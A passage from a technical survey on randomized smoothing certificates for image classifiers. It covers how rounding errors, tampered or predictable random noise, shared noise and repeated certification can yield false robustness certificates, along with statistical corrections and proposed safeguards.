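The method suits images because their values come from a short list. For other data, Voráček and Hein suggest certifying the nearest point on a grid and subtracting the distance to it from the radius. Rounding inside the network does not invalidate the certificate, since the base classifier can be any function, but its output must not depend on earlier calls. A classifier that returned one class for its first million calls and another afterwards could easily get a false certificate.

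### Rounding errors without sampling

Certificates that involve no sampling can also be false because of rounding. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for inputs just inside the computed radius that changed the classifier's answer. They succeeded more than half the time on random linear classifiers, whose certified radius has an exact formula, and up to 15% of the time on a neural network for MNIST digits with a standard verifier. These rates use ordinary software to measure the perturbation's length, and a stricter measurement gave lower rates that were still above zero. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a safe fix, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every calculation.

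Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. Its correctness proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. But someone who controls the network's weights can make its rounding errors much larger. A modified MNIST network kept a test accuracy of 98.3%, yet at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual radius were false. For a modified CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. Murray's own certifier also bounds the network's rounding error. It rejected every certificate already shown to be false and lost few valid ones except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding error before deployment recovered most of the loss.

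The exact counts in Section 8 are less exposed to this problem because their proof requires only that the network return the same output whenever it receives the same noisy image, however it rounds intermediate results. Even this requirement can fail. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) notes that parallel hardware can add numbers in a varying order, and that the order and the precision both affect the result. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

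Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and behave differently on the machine where they are deployed. These networks misled every verifier in their tests. None of the verifiers used smoothing, but the same trick should work against a smoothing certificate, which also applies only to the network as it behaved during certification.

### A tampered random generator

Most software gets its noise from a pseudo-random generator, a formula whose output only looks random. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied an attacker who tampers with the generator so that the noise is no longer Gaussian. The votes are then a fair sample from the wrong distribution, so the confidence bound applies to the wrong probability. Integer noise does not prevent this, because that method assumes fair random bits.

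The experiment used 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples each. The strongest of the hidden attacks made the radius more than 1.5 times as long for 28% of the images compared. One radius became 81 times as long, but the largest possible radius at these settings is 0.80, so that image's untampered radius was at most 0.01. The smaller increases may matter more, because Cohen and colleagues found adversarial examples on ImageNet for 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% at twice the radius.

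A standard set of randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, missed the subtler attacks at the smallest recommended sample size and reliably detected them only with more than 100,000 bits. One attack also passed a common normality test. Dahiya and colleagues call for standards that test the distributions machine learning actually uses. They say running such tests continuously would take too long, so auditors would also have to inspect the generator's code.

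### Noise that the attacker knows

Good noise can still be predictable. Researchers often fix the random number generator's starting number, or seed, so that others can reproduce their results. If a deployed system does this, an attacker may be able to compute all n noise draws before choosing an input.

If every input is tested with the same noise set, the vote is a fixed function of the input, and an attacker can search for an input that makes it wrong. The guarantee limits the share of noise sets that produce a false certificate for any one input, but not the number of inputs for which a particular noise set produces one. If an attacker tries 10,000 inputs that each have a 0.001 chance of a false certificate, about ten will succeed, and a search guided by the model's gradients could succeed much more often.

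If smoothing uses a single noise draw ε that the attacker knows, it gives no protection, because the attacker can target the base classifier at x + ε. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that an adversary can break the coverage of RCP1, their one-sample method, if the noise is fixed.

A certificate computed with fresh noise at the clean input remains valid even if an attacker knows the deployed system's noise, because the certificate concerns the exact smoothed classifier. But the deployed system only estimates that classifier's answer, and the estimate is unreliable when an attacker knows the noise. The system should therefore draw its noise from a secret seed after the input arrives.

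### One set of noise for every image

Each image's guarantee still holds when the same noise is shared across a test set, provided that nobody chose the images or the model by looking at the noise. The votes on each image are still independent draws, but the errors on different images become correlated. Voráček and Hein accept this correlation because the literature does not require independent failures.

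Suppose, as an extreme case, that a test set contains 10,000 nearly identical images, each with a 0.001 chance of a false certificate. The expected number of false certificates is ten whether the images share the same noise or each have their own. With separate noise, the number will usually be between 4 and 16, but with shared noise all the images succeed or fail together, so there are no false certificates 99.9% of the time and 10,000 otherwise. Real test images differ much more, so their errors are probably only weakly correlated, but the guarantee doesn't limit how strong the correlation can be.

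### Ten false certificates in 10,000

With α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images can be as high as ten. Most would overstate the radius only slightly. If $p_A$ is 0.9 and a bound from 100,000 samples fails, it typically exceeds $p_A$ by about 0.0003, which makes the radius about 0.002σ too large.

A published certified accuracy counts these false certificates as successes. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues give a correction. Let a be the share of the m test images that CERTIFY classifies correctly and certifies at radius r. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy on the test set is at least

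$$\frac{a-\alpha-e}{1-\alpha},\qquad\text{where}\quad e=\frac{L}{3}+\sqrt{2L\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}\quad\text{and}\quad L=\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{m}.$$

Subtracting α removes the expected share of false certificates, and e allows for the chance that the actual share is higher. With α = ρ = 0.001, the correction lowers an accuracy of 42% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to 41.8%, and one of 49% on 500 ImageNet images to 48.0%. Cohen and colleagues considered the difference negligible and reported uncorrected figures.

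The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which requires runs on different images to be independent, and they are not if they share noise. Markov's inequality does not need independence, and it bounds the chance of k or more false certificates by αm/k. At 95% confidence and m = 10,000, this gives a limit of 200 false certificates, compared with about 19 from the formula above.

A union bound also works without independence. Certifying each image with α = 0.0000001 makes all 10,000 certificates true with probability at least 0.999. At 100,000 samples per image, this reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. The union bound seems the better choice when images share noise, or when even one false certificate would be serious.

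Both corrections apply only to the images in the test set. Extending the result to new images requires a further allowance for how the test images were sampled.

### Certifying again until it works

Rerunning CERTIFY on an input until it returns a large enough radius invalidates the guarantee, as Section 5 showed for repeated tests within one experiment. Attempts are harder to track outside an experiment, because a company can report only its best run and a user can keep resubmitting the same image.

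One remedy is to divide α among the attempts, giving the j-th attempt α/(j(j+1)), as the doubling schedule in Section 5 does for checks. This requires recording every attempt. Storing the first result and returning it again is simpler, but an attacker can get a new draw by changing one pixel by one brightness level. A public service therefore has to limit the number of queries or accept that a persistent user will eventually see an error.

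Repeated testing can also mislead researchers who attack certificates. Jin and colleagues reported adversarial examples inside smoothing radii, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result. Voráček and Hein point out that the attack tried many perturbations and judged each by a sampled majority vote, so some would appear to change the predicted class by chance. Refuting a certificate requires showing with high confidence that the smoothed classifier returns a different class at the perturbed input.

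### Abstention inside the certified radius

CERTIFY may use 100,000 samples per image, while the deployed system runs PREDICT with 100. An attacker can then force abstentions with a perturbation inside the certified radius that pushes the top class's probability close to one half (Section 3).

In the example there, with $p_A$ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64, and a smaller radius of 0.51 leaves class A at least 60% of the votes on average. Even that margin is too small for 100 samples. With two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstains about 91% of the time at a probability of 0.6. The next table shows, for the same example, how far an attacker can move the input while PREDICT still returns A at least 99% of the time:

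| Noise samples in PREDICT | Probability of A needed | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

With 100 samples, the system reliably answers within less than half the certified radius. Using 1,000 samples nearly doubles that distance, which seems worth the extra computation if abstentions cause serious problems. A system could also start with 100 samples and draw more only when the vote is close, using a Section 5 test that allows this. An attacker could then force it to do more computation instead of making it abstain.

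Replacing PREDICT with a simple majority vote would be worse. Near the edge of the certified ball, the vote could return the wrong class almost half the time, without warning the user.

### What a certificate tells an attacker

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that certificates can reduce security, because an attacker who knows the published radius can start searching for adversarial examples just outside it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This helps against an attacker who sees only the model's answers, but anyone with a copy of the model can compute the radius themselves.

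The paper's wider concern is "security theater". A user who hears that a model has guaranteed robustness may drop other safeguards, although the guarantee covers only one kind of perturbation up to one size. The paper accepts that partial protection is still an improvement but argues that false confidence could cancel the benefit. It answers the objection that certificates are still a research tool for specialists by arguing that people in industry will read the same claims without knowing their limits. The paper offers no data on how users of certified models behave and calls for research on the question.

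Its most practical proposal is shared, open certification code that outsiders can audit. The proposal follows the example of OpenDP, a library for differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise to statistics. Differential privacy researchers showed in 2012 that floating-point rounding could break their guarantees, and Voráček and Hein note that OpenDP now includes mechanisms that account for it. A similar library for smoothing could include integer noise, a secure random number generator and a record of repeated attempts, so that research groups would not each have to build their own.
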